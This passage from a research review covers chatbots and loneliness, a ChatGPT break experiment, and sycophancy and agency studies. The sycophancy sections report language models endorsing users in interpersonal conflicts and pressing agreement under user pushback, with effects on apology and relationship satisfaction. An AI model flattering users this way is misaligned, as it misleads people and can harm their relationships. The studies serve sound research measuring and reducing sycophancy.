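Li thinks chatbot conversations may lack the chance to give support in return. Students were more likely to respond with empathy when they were texting a person, and looking after somebody else can make people feel that they matter. A simpler explanation is that a student who texts a classmate every day for two weeks has met someone new, whom they can also see in person, unlike Sam. Students paired with another person were also the most likely to keep up the routine after the study ended.

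This result seems to conflict with the 15-minute experiment, in which a chatbot helped as much as a stranger. But that experiment measured loneliness immediately after a single chat, while the student trial measured it after two weeks. Students were in a less negative mood after chatting with Sam than after writing in the journal, so Sam did help in the short term. The online workers in the 15-minute experiment would never meet their stranger again, so a stranger's main advantage over a chatbot had no time to appear.

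The trial had about a hundred students per group, so it could easily have missed a benefit of 0.1 SD from the chatbot. The researchers also stress that it gives no reason to think Sam made anyone lonelier. Dunn adds that students have many chances to meet people, so a chatbot might do more for someone who has few, such as an isolated older person.

Another study, described by PsyPost, did find a lasting benefit. It compared people who talked to Replika with people who had access to counselling and attended events about psychological health. The two groups were about equally lonely at the start, but the Replika group was less lonely one, three and five months later. It also had less social anxiety. Equal loneliness at the start doesn't make the groups as comparable as random assignment would, since people who are keen to try Replika may differ in other ways, such as being readier to do something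 about their loneliness. But the follow-up was longer than in any of the trials above. If a randomised trial found the same, it would be good evidence that a companion chatbot can do more than briefly improve someone's mood.

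## What happens when regular users stop?

Regular ChatGPT users who gave up AI assistants for two weeks became slightly less lonely and saw more people than users who gave them up for a day. Their mood did not clearly change. The main evidence comes from a deactivation experiment by Zhao and colleagues at Stanford, Oxford and Carnegie Mellon.

The drop in loneliness is surprising because most participants used ChatGPT for practical tasks. *A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing* (Dolan, 2026) reports that about 85% said they used AI most often for productivity, and that relationships and personal reflection made up only 3.2% of their past chats. Dora Zhao, the doctoral student who led the study, told Dolan that earlier research had left it unclear how such mundane uses affect wellbeing.

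### Two weeks or one day

The researchers recruited participants on Prolific between May and July 2026. They screened 7,900 American ChatGPT users, of whom 1,250 qualified and 625 took part. Participants had to have ChatGPT as their main assistant, use it for at least 15 minutes a day, have used it for at least a month, and use Chrome as their main browser. They also had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week.

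The experiment randomly assigned 306 people to stop using assistants for 14 days and 319 to stop for one day. The browser extension described earlier enforced the break. Participants were counted as breaking the rules if the extension detected them sending a message or if they admitted using an assistant. Those who followed the rules earned a bonus of $80 for two weeks or $5.71 for one day, the same daily rate. Both groups could also earn $22.25 for completing the surveys.

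Among those who finished the final survey, 81% of the two-week group and 92% of the one-day group kept to their break. Excluding the rule-breakers would undermine the random assignment, since people who can manage a fortnight without AI may have easier jobs. Including them probably makes the effect of a complete break look slightly too small. If the rule-breakers gained nothing, an average effect of 0.10 SD would mean an effect on the others of

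0.10 / 0.81 ≈ 0.12 SD.

### Less lonely, but no clear change in mood

The table shows how the two-week group differed from the one-day group, in standard deviations. A positive figure is an improvement for every measure except loneliness, where a negative figure is an improvement.

| Outcome | End of the break | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | −0.16 |
| Autonomy | No clear difference | +0.18 |
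| Competence | No clear difference | +0.18 |
| Mood | No clear difference | +0.08 (could be chance) |
| Other measures of wellbeing | No clear difference | +0.07 (could be chance) |

During the break, the two-week group also interacted with more people in person and spent more time socialising. Their social support scores on the Lubben scale rose too.

The trial could have missed an improvement in mood. The figures for two weeks after the break are compatible with anything from a slight worsening (0.07 SD) to an improvement of 0.22 SD, which would be larger than the effect on loneliness.

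The lasting drop in loneliness is harder to explain than the initial one. Participants were free to use AI again after the break, so if AI use crowds out contact with people, one might expect their loneliness to start returning. Zhao and colleagues found that participants used AI less than before the break, which may partly explain why it didn't, though participants may have overstated how much they cut down. They may also have kept up the contacts they had revived. For example, a man who phoned his brother about a broken boiler during the break might go on phoning him. Or participants may have come to believe that the break was good for them and reported less loneliness because of that belief.

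### Asking a person instead

Zhao and colleagues think AI assistants may displace practical help from other people as well as time spent with them. Some participants wrote that during the break they asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues instead of using AI as they normally would. Suppose Lena, the newcomer from earlier sections, needs a dentist. ChatGPT can give her a list in seconds. If she asks a colleague, the colleague may also tell her about a bad root canal and ask the next week how the appointment went.

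People have reasons to prefer asking a chatbot to asking a person. In the Korean study *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked ten frequent users to go without language models for four working days. One avoided asking others for fear of seeming like a "finger prince", Korean slang for someone who bothers people with questions he could easily look up. Another switched between chatbots for a second opinion rather than consult a person. But the break pushed participants to ask people for help, and two found that help more useful than the chatbot's.

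An experiment gives some support to the idea that AI displaces help from colleagues. In *AI-Induced Social Erosion* (Chow, Deng and colleagues, 2026), 248 office workers read short scenarios in which they did a work task with or without AI. After each one, they rated how much they would want a particular colleague's help, on a scale from 1 to 5. Their ratings were 0.24 points lower on average when the scenario included AI. The gap was widest for brainstorming (0.41 points), followed by proofreading (0.26). For looking things up, it was only 0.12 and could have been due to chance. That gap may have been small because people dislike bothering colleagues with factual questions anyway.

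Participants reported their intentions about imaginary colleagues, which may not match what people do at work. They also always read a scenario without AI before one with AI, which made it easy to guess what the researchers were testing. But they reacted more strongly to brainstorming than to searching, which someone simply trying to please the researchers would have had little reason to do.

Chow and colleagues also found that people were more willing to ask for help when they used AI in a workspace their coworkers could see. Using it privately lowered willingness by 0.31 points. Participants said that in a shared workspace they wouldn't have to describe the problem from scratch, and coworkers could see that they had already tried. So the effect of AI on contact between coworkers may depend partly on how an office sets it up.

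Students describe a similar loss in *All Roads Lead to ChatGPT* (2025), an interview study. They increasingly turned to AI instead of classmates for help, and some felt isolated and less motivated.

Losing some of these exchanges may do little harm, or even some good. A programmer whose junior colleague often interrupts her with questions may like him better if he takes most of them to a chatbot. Zhao and colleagues measured loneliness among people who stopped using AI, but didn't measure how the people they turned to for help felt about being asked.

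### Minutes a day and years of use

The break reduced loneliness by a similar amount whether people had used AI a lot or a little each day. This counts against the idea that every extra minute with a chatbot does more harm. Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026), a study of about 2,000 users of its chatbot Claude, likewise found that how people approached AI tended to be more closely linked to their wellbeing than how much they used it.

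It also fits the idea of displaced help. A quick question to a chatbot about a recipe can replace a long phone call with a friend, so a person who asks ten such questions in 20 minutes may lose more contact than one who spends an hour on a single report. By contrast, if chatbots mainly took up time that people would otherwise spend with friends, those who spent longest on them should have gained most from stopping.

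However, the trial could easily have missed a difference between heavier and lighter users. If the researchers had split participants into halves by daily use, the effects in the two halves would have had to differ by about 0.18 SD to be clearly distinguishable. For example, a reduction in loneliness of 0.19 SD among the heavier users and 0.01 SD among the lighter ones would only just have met that threshold. Everyone in the trial also used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, so it can't show whether they differ from people who open it once a week.

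Loneliness fell more among people who had used ChatGPT the longest. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the effect on social life may grow as AI becomes part of people's routines. For example, someone who has used it for three years may no longer think to ask their sister about a rash.

But people who signed up early may differ in other ways, such as working in technology or from home. Nobody randomly assigned them to join early, so comparing them with newer users has the same weakness as a survey.

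### Autonomy and competence after the break

Two weeks after the break, the people who had given up AI for longer also scored 0.18 SD higher on both autonomy and competence. Autonomy here means feeling that one acts by choice and in line with one's values, and competence means feeling able to do things well. Neither had clearly changed by the end of the break. Zhao and colleagues suggest that such changes may take longer than two weeks to appear.

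The diaries that Oh and colleagues collected suggest another reason for the delay. During the four days without AI, participants found web searches laborious, underestimated how long tasks would take, and put some off until the study was over. One accepted imperfect English in emails to a professor. Another described himself as "a developer who can't even catch a bug". It is hard to feel competent in these conditions, and people following a researcher's ban may not feel that they are acting freely.

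Yet the same people felt the work they did during the break was more their own. They understood it better because they had to follow the reasoning themselves, and some became clearer about which skills mattered in their profession. One decided that, as a researcher, she didn't need to learn to code without AI. Perhaps people feel strained during a break and proud afterwards, when they can also use the chatbot again.

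Ten people, six of them students, are too few to show that this is typical, and their diaries can't establish that it explains the larger trial's results. Those results could also be due to chance, because Zhao and colleagues tested many outcomes at several times. A difference that appears only at the last survey may well not appear again if the experiment is repeated.

### How reliable is the result?

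Participants knew how long they had to stop using AI, and they reported their own loneliness and social contact. The one-day break made the study's purpose harder to guess, but people paid $80 to go two weeks without AI may still have suspected that the researchers expected a benefit. If they had just been trying to report one, though, they would probably have reported better moods too, since questions about mood are at least as easy to answer favourably as questions about loneliness.

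A more serious problem is that 86% of the two-week group finished the final survey but only 74% of the one-day group did. The one-day break was partly meant to prevent such a gap. It probably failed because people in the two-week group had $80 at stake.

We can estimate how much the missing people could matter. If the one-day group had finished at the same rate as the two-week group, about 274 of its members would have taken the final survey instead of 237. For those 37 missing people to account for the whole difference in loneliness, they would have had to end up less lonely than the rest of their group by about

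0.10 × 274 / 37 ≈ 0.74 SD.

That would be a very large difference, so uneven dropout is unlikely to explain the whole result. But a gap of only about 0.07 SD would have been enough to push the result past the usual threshold for statistical significance. The researchers adjusted for dropout statistically, but this helps only as far as people's earlier answers predict who leaves and how they would have felt.

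The main analysis also departed from the plan the researchers had registered in advance. They had planned to compare the groups at the end of the break, adjusting for how people felt at the start, but instead used a model that included every survey and adjusted for participants' backgrounds. Using more surveys is a sensible way to gain precision, but the freedom to choose a model after seeing the data makes a chance finding more likely. When they ran a version of the original analysis, the estimates were similar in size and direction, which is reassuring.

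The trial was also small for an effect of this size. The researchers recruited enough people to detect a difference of at least 0.3 SD, three times the one they observed. Adjusting for participants' initial loneliness probably made the estimate more precise than planned, but it is still uncertain. With a p-value of 0.03, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.01 to 0.19 SD. If it is exactly 0.10 SD, an identical experiment would produce a statistically significant result only about six times in ten.

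The estimate is also more likely to be too high than too low, because an estimate smaller than about 0.09 SD would not have been statistically significant. If stopping AI really reduces loneliness by 0.05 SD, a trial of this size could find a significant effect only by overestimating it.

The results apply only to people willing to stop for $40 a week, which 2,895 of those screened were. A break might have very different effects on someone who can't do their job without ChatGPT. OpenAI partly funded the study through a research grant, but it had no role in the design, the analysis or the decision to publish, and the findings are not favorable to its product.

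### Compared with breaks from social media

Researchers have run many more experiments in which people stop using social media. The largest is *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025), with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users recruited before the 2020 US election. As in the AI trial, everyone had been using the product for at least 15 minutes a day, and the comparison group took a shorter break. One group received $150 to deactivate their accounts for six weeks, and the comparison group received $25 to deactivate theirs for one week.

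People who gave up Facebook for longer were happier and less depressed and anxious, by 0.06 SD on an index of all three. For Instagram, the improvement was 0.04 SD, which could be due to chance once the researchers accounted for the number of outcomes they tested. Completion rates differed by only about two percentage points between the groups, so dropout is much less of a worry than in the AI trial.

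The estimated effect of the AI break on mood two weeks later, 0.08 SD, was at least as large as the effect of leaving Facebook. Allcott and colleagues could distinguish the Facebook effect from chance because they had about 30 times as many participants, so these results don't show that quitting social media improves mood while quitting AI doesn't. They didn't measure loneliness, so we can't compare the effects on it.

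Participants in the social media and AI trials also filled the freed time differently. Facebook users who stopped spent 37 fewer minutes a day on its app, but about three-quarters of that time went to other apps. Instagram users who stopped spent all of their freed time on other apps. People in the AI trial reported spending more time socialising. The comparison slightly favours the AI result because that result is self-reported, while Allcott and colleagues tracked phone use directly. Earlier social media experiments based on self-reports had suggested a larger shift to offline life than the tracking did.

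Smaller experiments have usually found larger benefits. Burnell, Meter and colleagues (2025), in *The effects of social media restriction*, combined trials from 32 articles, with 5,544 people, and found that restricting social media improved wellbeing by about 0.17 SD. *Effect of Social Media Constraints on Mental Health*, which combines 35 experiments, reports improvements of 0.22 SD in depressive symptoms and 0.36 SD in wellbeing. Its comparison groups had no restrictions, so participants could easily tell who was supposed to benefit. That may be one reason these figures are much higher than those of Allcott and colleagues, and a good argument for giving the comparison group a short break.

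Reviews of social media breaks also disagree. *The effects of social media abstinence on affective well-being and life satisfaction* (2025) covers only experiments in which people stopped completely. It found no clear effect on good or bad moods or on life satisfaction, whether the break lasted a day or nearly a month, according to PsyPost's *Taking a break from social media does not improve mental health*. Dozens of trials of social media breaks have not produced a consensus, so one trial of stopping AI use can't settle much.

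Taking a break from chatbots may affect loneliness differently than taking a break from social media. In a study without random assignment, people who cut back on social media for a week reported better mental health but no change in loneliness (HealthDay's *One week less on social media linked to better mental health*). Someone who leaves Instagram may escape upsetting posts but also lose touch with a cousin who only writes there, while someone who stops using ChatGPT for recipes and spreadsheets doesn't lose contact with anyone.

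Allcott and colleagues caution that the effects could differ if many people stopped at once, and this may matter even more for AI. In *All Roads Lead to ChatGPT*, students who asked classmates for help were often given a chatbot's answer or told to ask a chatbot themselves. A participant who is the only one to give up AI must rely on friends and colleagues who still use it. If a whole office stopped for two weeks, people would have to answer each other's questions themselves. The effect on loneliness might then be larger, or it might be smaller if everyone were too busy catching up on work to talk.

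## Do chatbots that agree with their users change how people see friends and family?

People who discussed personal dilemmas with a flattering chatbot for three weeks were slightly less satisfied with their contact with other people than those whose chatbot stayed neutral. They spent as much time with others, and their mood was no different. A single conversation can have a more obvious effect, as people are less willing to make up after a quarrel when a chatbot takes their side than when it criticises them.

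### One quarrel, three answers

Suppose Lena's sister forgets her birthday, and Lena ignores her sister's messages for a week. Lena then asks a chatbot whether she is right not to answer. An affirming chatbot might write that her hurt makes complete sense and that she doesn't owe anyone a reply. A neutral one might write that waiting gives her time to calm down but leaves her sister unsure what is wrong. A challenging one might ask whether her sister knows what she did wrong.

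The affirming answer is sycophantic if the chatbot would have sided with Lena no matter what she had done. If her sister had ignored the birthday on purpose, the same answer might be fair. Because one answer rarely shows whether a chatbot is sycophantic, researchers count how often it sides with users when other people would not.

Earlier tests mostly measured how often chatbots agreed with false statements, such as that Nice is the capital of France. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) took a broader approach, measuring how often chatbots affirm what users do, think and believe about themselves. A chatbot can affirm users even while contradicting them. For example, if Lena writes that she thinks she did something wrong, the reply "You did what's right for you" contradicts her but affirms what she did.

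The researchers gave 11 language models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum had voted against the poster every time, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average. One poster had hung rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top answer on Reddit was that visitors should take their rubbish home, whereas GPT-4o's reply called the intention to clean up "commendable" and the lack of bins unfortunate, according to The Decoder.

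When people answered ordinary requests for advice, they endorsed what the asker had done or planned 39% of the time. Cheng and colleagues report that the models' rate was 48% higher, though their chart suggests they mean percentage points, which would make it about 87%. But these rates cover only answers that clearly took a side. The typical model took a side on 885 of the 3,027 questions, so most of its answers neither endorsed nor rejected the asker's choice outright.

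### Making up after a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being in a quarrel where Reddit users had judged them in the wrong, and read a single reply. In the third, 800 people discussed a real past quarrel with a chatbot over eight rounds. Some participants got replies that endorsed their behaviour, and others got replies that criticised it. The table shows the difference in ratings between people who got endorsement and those who got criticism, in points on a scale from 1 to 7. The figures for imagined quarrels come from one of the two experiments.

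| Rating | Imagined quarrel | Own quarrel |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the chatbot's ability | +0.47 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the chatbot's integrity | +0.61 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of using it again | +0.83 | +0.61 |

Endorsement changed people's views of their own quarrels at most half as much as it changed their views of imagined ones, perhaps because people have firmer opinions about events they lived through. Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the quarrel. Half of those who had received endorsement apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had received criticism.

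Friendly wording made no clear difference to how much a reply influenced participants' view of the quarrel. Participants trusted a reply less if they believed an AI had written it, but that belief made no clear difference to the reply's influence either.

The main weakness is that these experiments compare flattery with disapproval. If 60% of people would have apologised without any advice, flattery stopped 10 people in every hundred from apologising and criticism persuaded another 15 to do so. If 75% would have apologised anyway, flattery explains the whole gap. Cheng and colleagues considered a neutral comparison, but found that people often took neutral replies as approval.

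An experiment that included people without a chatbot found that flattery does not necessarily make users more stubborn. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people decisions such as how to invest money or how much of it to share. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with a chatbot, which gave 63% more arguments for their leaning than against it. Yet people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than they did without a chatbot. Even a chatbot instructed to flatter more did not push them further apart than having no chatbot.

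Conlon and Schwardmann think the useful information in the chatbot's advice outweighed the flattery. That may be less likely when the advice is about a quarrel, because a chatbot can explain the risks of an investment but has only Lena's account of her sister.

### What people want from a friend

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compares sycophantic chatbots with neutral ones in five studies of 3,075 American adults. In the first study, 228 people described a personal problem and rated how important different kinds of support would be, either from someone close to them or from an AI.

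Another 391 people discussed a personal problem with a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot and rated the support they got. The table shows both studies' results in standard deviations.

| Kind of support | Wanted more from a person than from AI | Sycophantic chatbot gave more than neutral one |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional (understanding and care) | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Esteem (validation and recognition of strengths) | 0.64 | 0.73 |
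| Certainty about what to do | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| Information (advice and new perspectives) | −0.04 (could be chance) | 0.07 (could be chance) |

The sycophantic chatbot gave people more of what they mainly want from friends and family, but its advice was not clearly more useful. Neither study compared a chatbot with an actual friend, so we don't know whether the chatbot gave as much support as a friend would.

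In the next study, 592 people named the friend, partner or relative they would normally turn to, then discussed their problem with one of the two chatbots. Those who used the sycophantic chatbot expected to need 0.18 SD more effort to make that person understand them than those who used the other chatbot. A randomly chosen user of the sycophantic chatbot would expect more effort than a randomly chosen user of the other about 55% of the time. Users of the sycophantic chatbot also felt more strongly that they had already talked the problem through enough (0.26 SD). Both differences were larger among people who had named a friend or relative than in the whole sample, which also included those who had named a partner.

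Participants only predicted how the conversation would go. Lena might dread explaining the quarrel to a colleague, then find that he understands at once. Feeling that she has already talked enough could matter more than this dread, because she may then never raise the quarrel with him. This would be another way chatbots displace contact with people, though it might be a relief to a colleague who has often heard about her sister.

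### Three weeks of agreement

Ibrahim and colleagues ran a three-week trial to see whether these effects last. The 1,364 adults who took part resembled the US population in age, gender and ethnicity. They were randomly assigned to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Every version used GPT-4o and started each conversation with no memory of earlier ones. The neutral version needed an extra step that removed approving language, because language models tend to flatter by default.

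People who used the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-world social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those who used the neutral one. The gap of 0.19 points (0.20 SD) is equivalent to about one person in five answering one point lower. If the groups were the same size, the true gap could plausibly be from about 0.05 to 0.33 points.

The sycophantic chatbot also reduced people's preference for asking friends and family for advice rather than AI, by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale. The difference appeared early and lasted throughout the trial. The researchers write that users "became" nearly as likely to ask the chatbot as to ask those close to them, but the trial can't show how far anyone's preference moved, because the first survey asked about AI chatbots in general and later ones asked about the chatbot each person was using.

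Participants felt better understood by their chatbot as the weeks passed, especially if it was sycophantic. This had no clear benefit elsewhere, as they felt no better understood by other people and were no more willing to accept that they might be wrong. In the UK trial of relationship-seeking chatbots, by contrast, participants felt less well understood by their chatbot over time.

There are several reasons for caution about the fall in satisfaction:

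- The researchers had registered satisfaction as an exploratory measure. Of their four main outcomes, only the preference for AI over people showed a clear difference. They corrected for comparing several chatbots, but not for testing many outcomes.
- They chose topics where uncritical approval could do harm. A person who mostly asks for recipes gives a chatbot much less to be sycophantic about.
- The paper's main text gives no satisfaction figure for people without a chatbot. Perhaps flattery lowered satisfaction, or perhaps the neutral chatbot raised it by helping people see the other side.

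The three-week trial tested ordinary adults, while most public concern about sycophancy has focused on rare cases, such as chatbots reinforcing delusions. Prior trust in AI advice did not make people in the trial easier to sway, but a positive attitude to AI did in one of the experiments by Cheng and colleagues.

### Do people start to expect more of each other?

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that being easily understood by a chatbot raises the standard people apply to others. When Lena tells a chatbot a story, it responds at once, never interrupts and needs nothing in return. When she tells her colleague, he mixes up the names, asks her to start again and begins talking about his own brother. He listens as well as he did last month, but may now seem a worse listener by comparison.

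The trial gives this idea some support. People who used the neutral chatbot felt better understood by other people than by the chatbot, by a margin of 0.56 points. Among those who used the sycophantic chatbot, the gap was only 0.13 points. In the researchers' statistical model, this narrower gap accounted for 41% of the difference in satisfaction. The difference could not be explained just by how well people felt the chatbot understood them.

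But the gap depends partly on how well people feel their friends understand them, which is similar to how satisfied they are with those friends. If a friend lets someone down in the second week, that person will probably give the friend lower ratings on both, and the gap will narrow even if they never compare the friend with a chatbot. The researchers did not randomly assign how understood people felt, so the 41% could reflect this overlap between the two ratings.

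Sycophantic chatbots might also lower satisfaction by convincing people that others are to blame. Ibrahim and colleagues tested this in another experiment with 1,099 people. After one conversation about a conflict, people who used a sycophantic chatbot did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than people who used a neutral one. This makes it more likely that some of the effect Cheng and colleagues found came from their critical chatbot, although the two teams measured different things.

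Bad advice is harder to rule out as a cause of the change in satisfaction. In the three-week trial, the sycophantic chatbot gave more self-centred advice, and participants said they were more likely to follow it. If Lena keeps ignoring her sister, the next family dinner may really be less pleasant, even if it lasts as long as usual. Ibrahim and colleagues call the change "perceptual rather than behavioral" because people spent no less time with others, but time spent together is a poor measure of how the conversations went. Researchers could ask participants' friends and relatives about those conversations, without telling them which chatbot each participant had used.

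### Given the choice

In their last study, Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try all three kinds of chatbot, unlabeled and in random order. When asked which one they most wanted to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic version, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance. Those who picked it were more likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say its advice was the most useful. Each conversation lasted only three rounds, so the choice reflects a first impression.

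*맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026) describes a study by Braiden Hall and William Hart in which 438 people discussed a relationship problem with a chatbot. Participants enjoyed a validating chatbot more than one that disagreed with them, but felt they learned more from the one that disagreed. A chatbot with no special instructions had much the same effects as the validating one.

People don't always want more flattery, though. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, participants found the extra-flattering version less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. They were making decisions about matters such as money, where they may have wanted information more than comfort. Another possible explanation is that ordinary chatbots already agree with people about as much as people like.

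### Are newer chatbots less sycophantic?

The three-week trial used a version of GPT-4o from November 2024. Newer models are not reliably less sycophantic. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of Google's models, found that the average sycophancy score rose from 1.43 for Gemini 2.0 to 1.83 for Gemini 2.5, then fell to 1.48 for Gemini 3.0. Conlon and Schwardmann found no clear trend across 54 models from eight companies.

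Cheng and colleagues suspect that companies make chatbots more sycophantic by training them on what users like. Studies of openly available models suggest this is only part of the explanation. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) finds that the largest increase in sycophancy generally comes earlier, when developers train a model on example conversations. According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), models already tend to defer to a user's claim before that stage, when they have only learned to predict text. The tendency to drop a correct answer when the user objects appears mostly after the later training.

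Sycophancy is especially common in conversations about relationships. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports sycophantic behaviour in 9% of conversations where people asked Claude what to do in their own lives, but in 25% of those about relationships. Relationships were the subject of 12% of these conversations, so they account for about a third of the sycophantic ones:

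0.12 × 0.25 / 0.09 ≈ 0.33.

Users pushed back more often in conversations about relationships, and Claude was twice as likely to be sycophantic when they did (18% vs. 9%). In a later test, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6. Anthropic used another Claude model to grade the conversations, and that model may have missed some sycophancy or mistaken ordinary kindness for it.

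Harder tests produce much higher figures. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, had eight recent models talk to simulated users who kept pressing for agreement over five messages. They counted a conversation as sycophantic if it contained at least one clear instance, and separately counted cold replies that ignored or distorted what users had shared about themselves. They repeated the test after telling the models to put accuracy first. The table gives the percentage of conversations that failed in each way.

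| Model | Sycophantic, usual instructions | Sycophantic, accuracy first | Cold, usual instructions | Cold, accuracy first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 26.2 | 0.8 | 26.4 | 40.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 27.4 | 3.1 | 0.9 | 15.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 49.2 | 7.3 | 1.8 | 12.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 64.4 | 7.4 | 5.5 | 41.8 |

The eight models, given their usual instructions, failed most often on family and friends (57% on average) and intimate relationships (56%), and least often on science and technology (30%). The researchers designed the scenarios to provoke sycophancy and favoured those that one model had already failed, so these figures don't show how often sycophancy occurs in everyday use. Of the sycophantic passages they located, 94% came after the first reply, so single-question tests would miss most of the sycophancy that someone like Lena might encounter when she keeps arguing her side.

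A chatbot can avoid sycophancy without being cold. When Pulipaka and colleagues instructed GPT-6 Astra to be both honest and warm, it was sycophantic in 8.2% of conversations and cold in none. But they had tuned those instructions to their own scoring rules, so the improvement may be smaller elsewhere.

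## Do frequent users keep a sense of control over their thinking and choices?

Many people who use chatbots every day say AI makes them more capable, though some worry their own skills are fading. In experiments, people who had a chatbot's help for about ten minutes did somewhat worse on their own afterward than people who had no help. Researchers have barely tested the effects of months of heavy use.

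### Three kinds of control

Suppose Lena is deciding whether to renew the lease on her flat. ChatGPT advises her to stay and drafts an email to the landlord, which she sends. To study her sense of agency, a researcher could ask whether she feels that the decision and the email came from her. To study her autonomy, the researcher could ask whether staying fits what she cares about and whether she would stand by it on reflection. The researcher could also ask whether she could have weighed the options and written the email without help.

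The answers can differ. Lena may feel that the decision was entirely hers even though ChatGPT never mentioned sharing a house with colleagues, the option she would have liked best. Or she may know that ChatGPT wrote the email and be glad, because she would rather spend the evening at a concert.

*AI-Mediated Self* (2026), a review of research on how people use computers, distinguishes *perceived* autonomy, the feeling of being free, from *material* autonomy, which is real authority over a decision and the practical capacity to use it. It warns that AI systems can create an illusion of freedom while narrowing people's choices. A questionnaire about feeling free would not detect that narrowing.

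| Question | Measure | Tried with frequent chatbot users? |
|---|---|---|
| Did this come from me? | Ratings of control and ownership | Mostly in one short task, whatever people's usual use |
| Did this come from me? | Intentional binding | No known study |
| Is this what I really want? | Scales of autonomy and competence | Yes, when regular users took a break |
| Is this what I really want? | Signs of lost judgement in conversations | Yes, but mixed in with occasional users |
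| Could I do it alone? | Tests after the AI is gone | No known study of heavy users |

### The feeling of having done something

The simplest way to measure a sense of agency is to ask about it. In *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (Didion, Garaialde and Coyle, 2026), people played a game in which they told a computer to move a ghost left or right, then rated how much they had caused the movement, from 0 (not at all) to 4 (fully). However, people may work out such a rating instead of reporting a feeling. For example, a player who remembers pressing a key can conclude that she must have caused what followed.

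Researchers can measure people's sense of control without asking them about it, using an effect called *intentional binding*. When people do something on purpose and it has a clear effect, they tend to judge the two events as closer together in time than they were. If Lena flicks a switch and a lamp lights up half a second later, she might guess that the gap was 0.4 seconds. If somebody else pushed her finger onto the switch, she would probably guess a longer gap. Researchers take the shortened gap as a sign that she felt she had caused the lamp to light up.

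In the ghost game, a player pressed a key, a synthetic voice announced a direction less than a second later, and then the ghost moved. The 47 players in the analysis underestimated the gap between the key press and the voice by about 42 milliseconds, after an adjustment for the gap's length. They overestimated the gap between the voice and the movement by about 31 milliseconds, though that difference could be due to chance. Didion and colleagues conclude that people instinctively felt agency over the computer's first response but not over the final outcome.

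In their ratings, however, players who had chosen the direction themselves mostly said they had caused the ghost to move. Those who had only pressed the spacebar and let the computer pick a direction mostly said they had not, even when the ghost went where they wanted. So a person who gives a computer precise instructions may judge the result to be their own doing without having felt that way at the time.

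The timing results are less clear than the ratings. The adjustment for length makes the errors average about zero over the whole experiment, so if one gap seems shortened, the other will seem lengthened. The difference between the gaps is therefore better supported than the claim that players felt no agency over the outcome. The researchers also timed the second gap from the computer's voice instead of the player's key press.

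Psychologists also disagree about what binding measures. *Forced Yet Free* (2026), a paper on how magicians steer choices that still feel free, cites researchers who argue that binding comes from seeing one thing cause another and has nothing to do with intention.

An older experiment is closer to what chatbots do. A computer helped people click on targets by making the targets attract the pointer. *Replicating and Applying a Neuro-Cognitive Experimental Technique in HCI Research* (2013) reports that people kept their sense of agency with modest help but lost some of it once the help passed a certain level, even though the computer had correctly identified what they wanted. An assistant that does exactly what it is told could therefore still leave its user feeling less in control of the result.

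None of these experiments used a chatbot, and binding would be hard to measure with one. Binding shows up as timing errors of a few hundredths of a second over gaps of less than a second, but a chatbot may take ten seconds to reply.

### Whose essay is it?

Studies of writing come closer to everyday chatbot use. They usually measure *psychological ownership*, which *Who Owns the Text?* (2026) defines as the feeling that something is "mine", whoever legally owns it.

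People feel less ownership of a text when they write less of it themselves. *Where Do I 'Add the Egg'?* (2025) reviews several experiments with this result, including one in which paragraph-long suggestions improved the writing but reduced ownership. The effort people put into their prompts also matters. In *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025), people who wrote longer prompts felt more ownership of the stories the AI produced.

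Feeling ownership of a text is different from claiming authorship of it. In an experiment with postcards, people whose messages were written entirely by an AI felt little ownership of them, yet did not name the AI as the author. Researchers call this the "AI ghostwriter effect". People are also more willing to claim authorship of a text when an AI helped them than when a person did, perhaps because no other person could feel cheated.

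People who write with a chatbot might also come to doubt that they can write, which would matter more than losing ownership of one postcard. In *Authorship Drift*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) asked 302 native English speakers to write an argumentative essay of at least 300 words in half an hour, with access to OpenAI's GPT-4.1. All of them had used a language model in the past month. Before each new message to the chatbot, they rated from 1 to 7 how confident they were of finishing the essay alone and how much they trusted the chatbot to help.

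Confidence generally fell over the session and trust rose. People who lost confidence were more likely to ask the chatbot to edit their text directly, while those who lost it and then regained it asked more often for feedback. People whose confidence stayed level felt more like the author of the finished essay, and more of it was their own work.

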